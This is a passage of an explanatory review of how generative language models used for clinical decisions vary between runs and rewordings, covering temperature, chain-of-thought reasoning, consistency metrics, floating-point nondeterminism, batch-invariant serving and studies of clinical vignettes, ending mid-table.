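# Consistency and reasoning in generative language models used for clinical decisions

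## How a language model reaches a clinical answer, and what consistency means

Generative language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to text. Given a few lines about a patient, such a model can propose a diagnosis, suggest the next test, or recommend whether to admit the patient to hospital. Much of its appeal in medicine is that it can do this for combinations of illness, age and medication that no textbook describes. Most earlier decision software could handle only the situations its programmers had foreseen.

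That earlier software was consistent in a way that language models are not. A dosing calculator returns the same number every time for the same weight and kidney function. A language model may recommend admission on Monday and discharge on Tuesday for the same patient described in the same words, or change its recommendation because someone rephrased the notes. People often call this a trade-off, arguing that the flexibility that lets a model reason about a new patient also makes it less consistent. Others see a fault that engineering can remove, or variation that medicine already accepts, since doctors vary too. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model generates text.

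### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred of these random choices.

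Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The softmax formula divides every score by it first. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. A shortcut for calculating the new probabilities by hand is to raise each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

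Suppose a model has read about a patient with pneumonia in an emergency department, and its next token will be its recommendation. It gives "admit" a probability of 0.6 and "discharge" 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 raises each probability to the power 1/0.5, or 2, which gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives new probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0.1 they are about 0.98 and 0.02. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention software always picks the most likely token, and every run returns "admit".

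A doctor who ran the case ten times at temperature 1 would see something like six recommendations to admit and four to discharge, and could conclude that the model gave the two answers similar probabilities. At temperature zero she would see ten recommendations to admit, which would hide the near-tie even though nothing more is known about the patient.

Even the ten identical answers are not guaranteed in practice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents (programs that let a model act through other software, such as by placing orders), cites a 2024 finding by Atil and colleagues that accuracy varied between runs of models configured to be deterministic. This variation comes partly from how the hardware does its arithmetic, and not from the draw.

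### What a chain of thought adds

A model that answers immediately must weigh the whole case in the computation behind a single token. It can use more computation if it first writes a chain of thought. This is intermediate reasoning text, such as a list of possible diagnoses followed by the findings for and against each. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Users can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, the text they send to the model. Reasoning models write a long one without being asked, because their developers have trained them to.

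The chain of reasoning also moves the randomness from the final recommendation to an earlier step. Suppose the pneumonia patient has a low oxygen reading, and the model comments on it before recommending anything. With probability 0.4 it writes that the low reading is new, which makes "admit" nearly certain. With probability 0.3 it writes that the reading is normal for someone with this patient's chronic lung disease, and with probability 0.3 that the sensor had poor contact. Either of these comments makes "discharge" nearly certain. In any single run the final step therefore appears nearly certain, although the recommendation varies between runs because the earlier comment does.

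With these invented numbers, about 60% of runs at temperature 1 end in "discharge". At temperature zero, the model always opens with the most likely comment, that the reading is new, so every run ends in "admit", the minority answer at temperature 1. This can happen because temperature acts on individual tokens rather than on the decision, and in a chain of thought the most likely next step may not lead to the most likely conclusion.

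Users may not be able to set the temperature of a reasoning model. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but had to keep the providers' default settings for the reasoning models, which offer no temperature control.

### Repeatability, rewording consistency and generalisation

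The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines two terms for consistency in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance. Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility is the same closeness of agreement under "different, pre-specified conditions". The FDA has physical measurement in mind. The spread of readings shows repeatability when one nurse measures one patient twice with one device, and reproducibility when several nurses use several devices.

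Repeatability applies directly to language models, where it means how often a model gives the same answer when the identical input is run again under the same conditions. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a clear failure. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released this autumn, had to check a manufacturer's documents against a requirement that a study include at least two glucose meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. The model was given the same prompt five times in one day. Two runs produced opposite labels, and in the other three the model answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met. The two runs with opposite labels cited the same document but relied on different studies within it.

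Reproducibility is harder to apply to language models, because someone has to decide which conditions to change. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, adopt the FDA's wording and vary the style of reasoning that the prompt asks for. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) tests two models on bird flu and varies the wording, using five rewordings of the same question. A hospital might just as reasonably change the version of the model. The most pressing of these for clinical use is rewording consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when a case is described in different words with the same clinical content.

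That definition requires two wordings to mean the same thing, which is hard to check automatically. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. But Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that the usual automatic measures of similarity can also give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". A test that included such a pair would count a correct change of answer as a fault. They therefore keep a rewording only if a second program finds that each version implies the other, and they add a check by a language model and an audit by a clinician.

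An unchanging answer is not good in itself, since a program that printed "admit" for every patient would be perfectly consistent under rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) accounts for this in its tests of ethical dilemmas in medicine. Besides paraphrasing each vignette (a short written patient case), it includes a control version that reverses what matters, so that a patient who preferred treatment A now prefers treatment B. The answers of the three models tested changed sharply only under the reversal, as they should.

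Measuring consistency also requires deciding what counts as the same answer. "Admit" and "admit to intensive care" match if only the decision to admit is compared, but differ if the level of care also counts. The bird-flu study scores similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, while the glucose-meter study compares labels, cited files and cited passages separately. For an agent that places orders, *Same Patient, Different Order* proposes comparing the order itself, including its contents and where it goes. The same model can appear consistent or erratic depending on the standard, so a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

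Generalisation means correctly handling cases and descriptions that did not appear in training. A model can be consistent without generalising, because consistency requires only that its answers agree, not that they are right. A paper checklist, for example, is perfectly repeatable but does not generalise, because it gives no guidance for a patient whose problem is not on it.

### Consistency and correctness

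Take a patient who does need a hospital bed, and a model that answers ten times. The runs can fall out in four ways.

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer every time** | 10 admit: dependable | 10 discharge: a stable error |
| **Answers vary** | 7 admit, 3 discharge: usually right | 3 admit, 7 discharge: usually wrong |

The stable error is the most troublesome of these, because repeating the question will never expose it. Varying answers give some warning that the case is difficult, if someone runs it more than once. Consistency tests cannot separate the left column from the right, and are not designed to. The FDA notes that a precision study, its term for a test of repeatability and reproducibility, does not measure the clinical reference standard, which is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Such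 studies are therefore inexpensive, but a device can do very well in one while being wrong about every patient.

Conversely, accuracy figures do not measure consistency. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change any system's accuracy, yet between 8% and 23% of the individual answers changed. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. A ranking by accuracy would not show that, for twenty patients, the answer depended on the phrasing.

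The paper calls such instability "disqualifying" in the clinic. That seems right for reading a tissue sample, which has a correct answer, but less clearly so for judgement calls, where competent doctors may reasonably choose differently. In those cases the distinction between the table's two columns disappears, and a model that gives two different but defensible plans has made no error in either run. The inconsistency may still cause trouble, since two similar patients could receive different plans for no reason that anyone can give them.

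### Putting numbers on consistency

Four measures do most of the work in the research on this subject. All of them start from running a case several times.

The simplest measure is the share of identical answers, usually the percentage of runs that match the most common one. In the glucose-meter example, it is three out of five, or 60%. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* instead reports a flip rate, the fraction of runs that differ from the majority answer. Some researchers count matching pairs of runs, a measure that is easy to confuse with the first but gives lower numbers. Five runs make ten pairs, and in the glucose-meter example only three of them agree, or 30%.

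Binary entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable an answer is when there are two options. If one answer comes up with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 0 when the answer never changes and 1 when both answers are equally likely.

If the runs are independent, the chance that all k succeed is p^k, where p is now the chance that a single run is right. Rabanser and colleagues call this measure pass^k and credit it to Yao and colleagues (2024). A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It makes a model look much better and suits a programmer who can try five solutions and keep the one that works, but a patient usually gets only one attempt.

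Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes with the score (2p−1)², where p is the probability that the model succeeds. The score comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1−p), which equals (2p−1)². A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

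A model that is right in 90% of its runs on a case has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being right in all of five runs. Its score is 0.8², or 0.64, and its entropy is 0.47 bits. The table compares these values with those for other success rates, assuming two possible answers.

| Right in | Share matching the most common answer | All five runs right | Entropy (bits) | (2p−1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of runs | 0.99 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
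| 90% | 0.90 | 59% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 8% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.001% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Every measure except the chance of five successes gives the same score to a model that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, and gives a perfect score to the stable error in the bottom row. Only the chance of five successes, p^k, combines consistency with correctness, so it is the most useful single figure for a buyer but a poor one for a researcher who wants to study the two separately.

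The squared score treats all failures as alike, so a model that names a different wrong diagnosis in each run counts as perfectly consistent. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs, because small samples look more uniform than the process that produced them. With five runs, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, a coin toss averages 0.20 instead of 0, and the 90% model averages 0.71 instead of 0.64.

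Averaging over many cases can also hide differences between models. For example, one model might be right in 90% of runs on every case, while another is always right on nine cases in ten and always wrong on the tenth. Both have an accuracy of 90%. If each case is run five times, the first model is right all five times on 59% of cases, while the second is right all five times on 90% and has a perfect consistency score. The second model always fails on the same cases, so a hospital that identified them could avoid using the model for them. The hospital would have to find them by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, because repeated runs would not reveal them.

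### Three claims in one word

"Trade-off" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that a model that answers every wording of every case must make errors. Tests of existing models cannot establish this, however badly the models do, because a future model might do better. Establishing it requires a mathematical proof and an argument that the proof's assumptions hold in a clinic, where a system may be free to decline a question or pass it to a doctor.

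Another claim is that whatever improves a model's reasoning also increases its variation. Testing this causal claim requires running the same cases repeatedly on models that differ in little besides their size or the length of their reasoning. Size and reasoning may have different effects. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, but also that reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without that training. Consistency can also fall simply because a model is improving. If its chance of answering a hard case correctly rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to zero, and a further rise to 90% brings the score back to 0.64. A fair comparison has to allow for this effect.

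The remaining claim is that forcing a model to be consistent lowers its accuracy or its flexibility. Testing this requires measuring both in the same model before and after applying the remedy, on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Forcing consistency can in fact raise accuracy. For example, a model might face a hundred cases like the pneumonia patient, each with a 0.6 to 0.4 split and no chain of thought, where the likelier answer is right in sixty. At temperature 1, the model gets 52 right on average (36 of those sixty and 16 of the other forty). At temperature zero, it gets all sixty right, a gain of eight cases in a hundred, but it gets the other forty wrong every time.

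## Why the same question gets different answers

A model can give different answers to the same question for two reasons: it draws each token at random, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic varies with the number of other requests the server is handling. Users who can set the temperature to zero can turn off the random draw, but this doesn't remove the variation in rounding.

### What the random draw does

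Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured how consistently models that anyone can download answer the same question. They asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), and called the model "sure" if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter, whether or not that letter was correct.

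Lowering the temperature can be enough to make a model look sure. Suppose a model is asked the same question ten times, and at temperature 1 it gives one letter a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The chance that at least nine of the answers agree is about 15%. At temperature 0.3, the likelier letter's probability rises to 0.94, by the formula in the previous section, and that chance rises to about 90%.

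The table shows results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Mixtral combines several smaller networks. Each cell gives the result at temperature 0.3, then at 1.0.

| Model | Share of questions with a sure answer | Accuracy when sure | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
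| Llama-3-8B | 53% → 11% | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.59 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% → 50% | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% → 94% | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% → 87% | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 99% → 98% | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.68 |

Llama-3-8B gave consistent, correct answers to 43% of the questions at temperature 0.3, but to only 10% at temperature 1. It looks more accurate at the higher temperature in the top row because it stayed consistent only on the questions that were easiest for it, and its answers to those were nearly always right. Pinhanez and colleagues describe a trade-off between how often a model answers consistently and how often its consistent answers are correct.

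The larger models answered more than 90% of the questions consistently in all but one setting, but their mistakes were consistent too. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B got 19% of the questions wrong, and nearly all of those errors were consistent (18% of all questions). Llama-3-8B got 39% wrong, but its consistent errors made up only 10% of all questions. Asking each question ten times would therefore have flagged most of the smaller model's errors but hardly any of the larger model's.

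Some of this consistency may come from memorization. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that large models train on more text, so their training data is more likely to include the exam questions. The nine-out-of-ten rule can also miss large differences between runs. Mixtral's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 to 10 percentage points across runs, compared with less than one for the other models in the table. One bad run in ten would produce that pattern without any question being counted as inconsistent.

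The same test on MedQA compared four models, each trained further on medical text, with the general models they started from. MedQA has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with five options. These are the results at temperature 0.3.

| Medical model | Sure | Accuracy when sure | Base model | Sure | Accuracy when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 96% | 0.75 | Llama3-8B | 72% | 0.53 |
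| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 88% | 0.74 | Llama3-8B-instruct | 87% | 0.39 or 0.57 |
| BioMistral-7B | 75% | 0.34 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79% | 0.29 |
| medalpaca-7b | 49% | 0.29 | llama1-7b | 20% | 0.00 |

Medical training was associated with a much larger share of sure answers in two of the four pairs and made little difference in the other two. BioMistral's sure answers were often wrong, with stable errors on 49% of the whole exam. Raising the temperature had made the remaining sure answers more accurate on general knowledge, but it did not reliably do so on the exam. Llama3-8B's accuracy when sure fell from 0.53 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.41 at 1.0.

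Some of these figures may be wrong. The paper reports 0.39 for Llama3-8B-instruct, but its counts give 0.57. On MMLU-Redux, two Granite models of 2 and 8 billion parameters have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error. And llama1-7b was right on almost none of its sure answers, although guessing would get one in five right, so the scoring program may have counted some malformed reply as a repeated choice. The main contrasts do not depend on any of these rows.

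### Rounding, and the other people on the server

Even at temperature zero, the same question can produce different text because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits after each step.

When a computer rounds after each addition, the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The true sum is 1008. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and every token requires an enormous number of such sums.

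Adding the numbers in a fixed order would give the same sum every time, but the order can change with how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient. When the batch is small, the software splits each long sum across the chip so that no part of it sits idle, and when the batch is large, it can give each part of the chip whole sums to do. The same four numbers might be added as (a + b) + (c + d) when the server is quiet and as ((a + b) + c) + d when it is busy.

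Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified this dependence on batch size as the main cause. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which thousands of parallel calculations finish on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. The company showed that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times returned the same bits each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same replies, but a single user cannot control what other users send.

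To see the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

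Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A shift of three points could reverse a 51–49 preference for admitting a patient, but not a 60–40 one.

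Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, almost none of the tokens at the same position were the same.

Reasoning models write much longer texts and so encounter more near-ties between possible next tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models, two of them trained for reasoning, at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, compared with just under 2 for the two models without reasoning training. But AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points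 is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems the gap nearly closed, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.6 points for the reasoning models and 0.8 and 0.9 for the others.

The text of more than 90% of the first reasoning model's solutions to those 500 problems diverged at some point, but its accuracy barely changed. Most differences in text are similarly harmless. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's output differed in about a quarter of repeats at temperature zero, counting any change of wording. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero, and every version worked. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted changes in final answers instead, and found that a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of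 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

A guess of 2.5% may be too low or too high for a clinical recommendation. School mathematics has definite answers, and a model that can do it has few near-ties at the step that matters, while a judgement call may consist almost entirely of near-ties.

### The price of a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation as a remedy. Engineers rewrite the addition routines to add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With the new routines, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

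Adding numbers in a fixed order slows the server because it can no longer use the fastest way to split each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Gond and colleagues found that if one of eleven simultaneous requests needs a reproducible answer, all eleven slow down, and the server's output falls by more than half.

Later designs lose less speed. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in short stretches under fixed conditions and regenerate it from the first mismatch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pads every batch to a constant size with dummy entries while the model is generating text, so it can keep most of the fast routines. Xin and colleagues also keep fast routines and fix only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch.

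| Measured by | Quantity | Ordinary serving | Batch-invariant serving | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short replies | 26 s | 42 s | – |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second, 11 requests | 931 | 415 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time per step, 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 32.6 ms |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per token, relative to ordinary | 1 | 1.67 to 10.3 | 1.04 to 1.17 |

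The rows come from different models and machines, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. By November 2026, the smallest slowdown was 4% to 17%, which a hospital could probably accept. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant routines into a major open-weight model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the slowdown while the model generates text as negligible.

An alternative is to round less. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, reduced the share of diverging solutions from over 90% to 2.2% but doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise, storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

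None of these methods makes a model's answers permanent. Zhao and colleagues' method guarantees identical text only if the hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs stay the same. A hospital that replaced its GPUs could therefore be unable to reproduce some old answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers an adjustment that narrows the gap between number formats for less than 4% extra time, but it does not guarantee identical text. The paper also notes that reproducing answers exactly can matter for audit trails.

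A clinician who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply any of this, because the provider runs the server. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reports that hosted services do not guarantee identical output. It quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

The clinician often cannot remove the random draw either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models. OpenAI's service rejects a request to set it, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, accepts the same request without an error. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting causes no error and has no effect. A researcher could therefore report that a study was run at temperature zero when it was not.

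Researchers also disagree about whether to use temperature zero. *GYROval* cites a statistical objection from Miller. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large exam. Averaging many runs at temperature 1 gives each question a score equal to that chance, and the variance of the scores is 1/12. At temperature zero, every score becomes 0 or 1 and the variance is 1/4, so the exam would need three times as many questions for an equally precise average. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic output altogether and calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. That is a poor argument for letting server load affect a treatment recommendation. However, a fixed order of calculation settles a near-tie the same way every time without giving any medical reason for the choice.

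### Four judgement calls

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested models the way a busy doctor might use them. In March and April 2025, they typed four short vignettes into the public websites of six models, leaving all settings at their defaults. Each vignette ended with a yes-or-no question that hospital doctors are known to disagree on. They asked each question five times, in a new session each time.

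Two of the four questions were whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen just below the usual threshold, and whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. The other two were whether to discharge a man recovering from pneumonia whose kidney test had worsened slightly, and whether to give a woman a short-acting blood thinner while her usual one was paused before a procedure ("bridging"). The table shows each model's majority answer and how many of the five runs gave it.

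| Model | Transfuse? | Restart? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |
| GPT-o1 | Yes, 5 | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 4 | No, 5 |
| Grok 3 | Yes, 3 | No, 3 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 | No, 5 | No, 3 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |

In half of the 24 cells, the model changed its recommendation at least once. The ulcer patient was a 72-year-old woman who took apixaban because an irregular heartbeat put her at risk of a stroke. Doctors had cauterised the bleeding vessel, and on the second day she felt better, showed no signs of bleeding and was eager to go home.

 

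Restarting the drug too early risks another bleed, and waiting risks a stroke. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each generated advice against restarting in three runs and in favour in two. Landon and colleagues call such reversals "clinically meaningful flip-flops".

The consistency score is the share of runs that match the majority answer, and reported values go as low as 0.6. With five yes-or-no answers, at least three always match, so 0.6 is the lowest possible score. Coin tosses would average 0.69. Grok 3 averaged 0.65 over the four cases, so its answers were no more consistent than coin tosses.

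High consistency scores are just as hard to interpret. A model that departs from its usual answer in one run out of five, on average, still gives five identical answers about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, five identical answers are compatible with the model departing from its usual answer in up to 45% of runs. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 identical answers in a row.

Grok 3 also wrote by far the longest replies, in a stream-of-consciousness style, while OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system, wrote brief replies and never changed its answer. GPT-o1, a reasoning model, changed its answer on only one case. The six products differ in training, settings and much else, so comparing them cannot establish that length caused the difference in consistency. Commercial services may also store and reuse replies, which is why Pinhanez and colleagues mostly avoided such services.

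Gemini made a different kind of error with the pneumonia patient. In all five runs, it advised against discharge, which was defensible, but it justified that advice by misapplying the definition of acute kidney injury.

### A hundred runs per case

Shyr and colleagues ran every combination of case, prompt and model 100 times. The cases were 518 exam questions and 90 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness specialists have failed to identify. With five prompts and three models, this produced 912,000 replies, all at temperature 0.5.

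The researchers scored the 912,000 replies automatically because there were too many to read. For their main measure, a program converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. The semantic repeatability score is the average of this similarity over all pairs of runs.

Replies with similar embeddings can reach different decisions. Two replies may discuss the same symptoms for several paragraphs and differ only in the final diagnosis, so their similarity score will mostly reflect the shared discussion. The researchers also removed filler words such as "an" and "the" before scoring. Several standard lists of these words include "not", and using one would make "restart apixaban" and "do not restart apixaban" almost identical.

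A second measure, internal repeatability, averages the entropy of the model's token choices across a reply. Suppose a 200-token reply contains one even choice between "admit" and "discharge", worth 1 bit, and every other token has probability 1. The average entropy is 0.005 bits. On the researchers' scale, where the maximum entropy is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, the reply scores 0.999, even though the model was equally likely to recommend admission or discharge.

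Llama 3.2-1B, with only a billion parameters, had the best score for semantic reproducibility, which compares replies to different prompts. The researchers suggest that a small model has less capacity to overfit to the patterns of a particular prompt. But the model could also have scored well while giving inconsistent replies, because the researchers average the embeddings of all 100 replies to each prompt before comparing prompts. A model that switched between diagnosing meningitis and migraine equally often under every prompt would score close to 1.

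These weaknesses limit the study's best-known finding, that repeatability did not correlate with accuracy. The researchers tested this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using doctors' verdicts on replies from an earlier study. Under four of the five prompts, correct and incorrect cases had similar repeatability scores. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, higher internal repeatability was associated with correct diagnoses. The scores barely change when the diagnosis changes, so they are unlikely to track accuracy. When Pinhanez and colleagues compared the chosen answer letters directly, Llama-3-8B was right on 81% of its sure answers at temperature 0.3, compared with 59% of answers overall. Voting over repeated answers depends on this link between consistency and accuracy.

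Surprisingly, scores varied less between prompts for the undiagnosed patients than for the exam questions. The researchers think that unfamiliar, complex cases may lead a model to fall back on generic reasoning. The case descriptions were also longer and more detailed, which could have the same effect.

### Tumour boards and newer models

Hospitals often decide cancer treatment in a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared models with these boards or with guidelines. Only nine repeated identical questions, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. So for most of the published agreement rates, nobody knows whether a second run would have given the same figure.

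In repeated tests, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent for a group of 362 breast cancer patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on 100% of a set of head and neck cancer cases. Konzmann and colleagues take this as a sign that stability varies between models. That may be true, but the cancers and the studies also differed, and a full treatment plan can vary in many more ways than a single choice.

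Almost all the clinical results above come from models that their makers have since replaced, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Frontier models of 2026 hardly vary their answers between runs on dilemmas about medical values, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave contradictory labels to the same glucose-meter documents, as the previous section described.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) measured how much results varied between runs on a routine hospital task, finding names and other identifying details in clinical notes. It scored each run with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed details and false alarms. Scores from a single pass by a Claude Sonnet model had a standard deviation of 0.002. Scores from a multi-step pipeline using Claude Opus 4.8 had a standard deviation of 0.018, nine times as large but still less than 2% of the scale. The comparison does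 not show that the newer model is itself less consistent, because Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting and the pipeline had more steps at which runs could diverge.

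## Why rewording a case changes the answer

A model that chooses tokens without random sampling and adds its numbers in a fixed order gives the same reply every time it receives the same text. It may give a different reply if the text changes. If one nurse writes "SOB on exertion" and another writes "gets breathless when she walks", they have described the same symptom, but the model calculates its scores from two different sequences of tokens.

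A dosing calculator takes the patient's weight as a number, so the wording of a note doesn't affect its answer. A language model takes the note itself as input, and nothing in its design first reduces two differently worded notes to a common set of facts. It treats them alike only as far as it has learned to in training. It also learns what text usually surrounds each phrase. "Myocardial infarction" is common in journals and discharge summaries, while "heart attack" is common in news reports and worried questions on internet forums, and the text that follows in those places gives different kinds of advice. The choice of phrase can therefore change a recommendation even when the patient's condition is the same. Developers can weaken these associations by training a model on pairs of paraphrases.

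A shift in the scores, like a rounding error, matters most in a near-tie. At temperature 1, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores. For the pneumonia patient with a 0.6 to 0.4 split between "admit" and "discharge", the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Suppose a rewording lowers it by 0.5, to −0.09. The probability of "admit" falls only from 0.60 to 0.48, but at temperature zero the recommendation changes from "admit" in every run to "discharge" in every run. A model can therefore be perfectly repeatable on each wording and still give different answers to different wordings of the same case. If the model had started at 0.95 for "admit", a gap of 2.94, the same shift would lower the probability only to 0.92 and the recommendation would not change.

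### Paraphrase and documentation style

Alkaeed and colleagues took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical sets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one in ten ways. These included spelling out abbreviations, swapping clinical terms for everyday ones, and recasting the case in the style of medical notes. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,761 passed every check, including the strict one for equal meaning described earlier. The researchers then gave these to 16 open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and recorded each model's most probable answer letter. Because they didn't sample answers at random, the changes in answers came from the wording alone.

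Across the 16 models, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer. The table gives results for five of the models on MedQA. Its last column shows how many questions a model got right with some wordings and wrong with others.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Rewordings that changed the answer | Questions where wording decided right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 11% | 15% |
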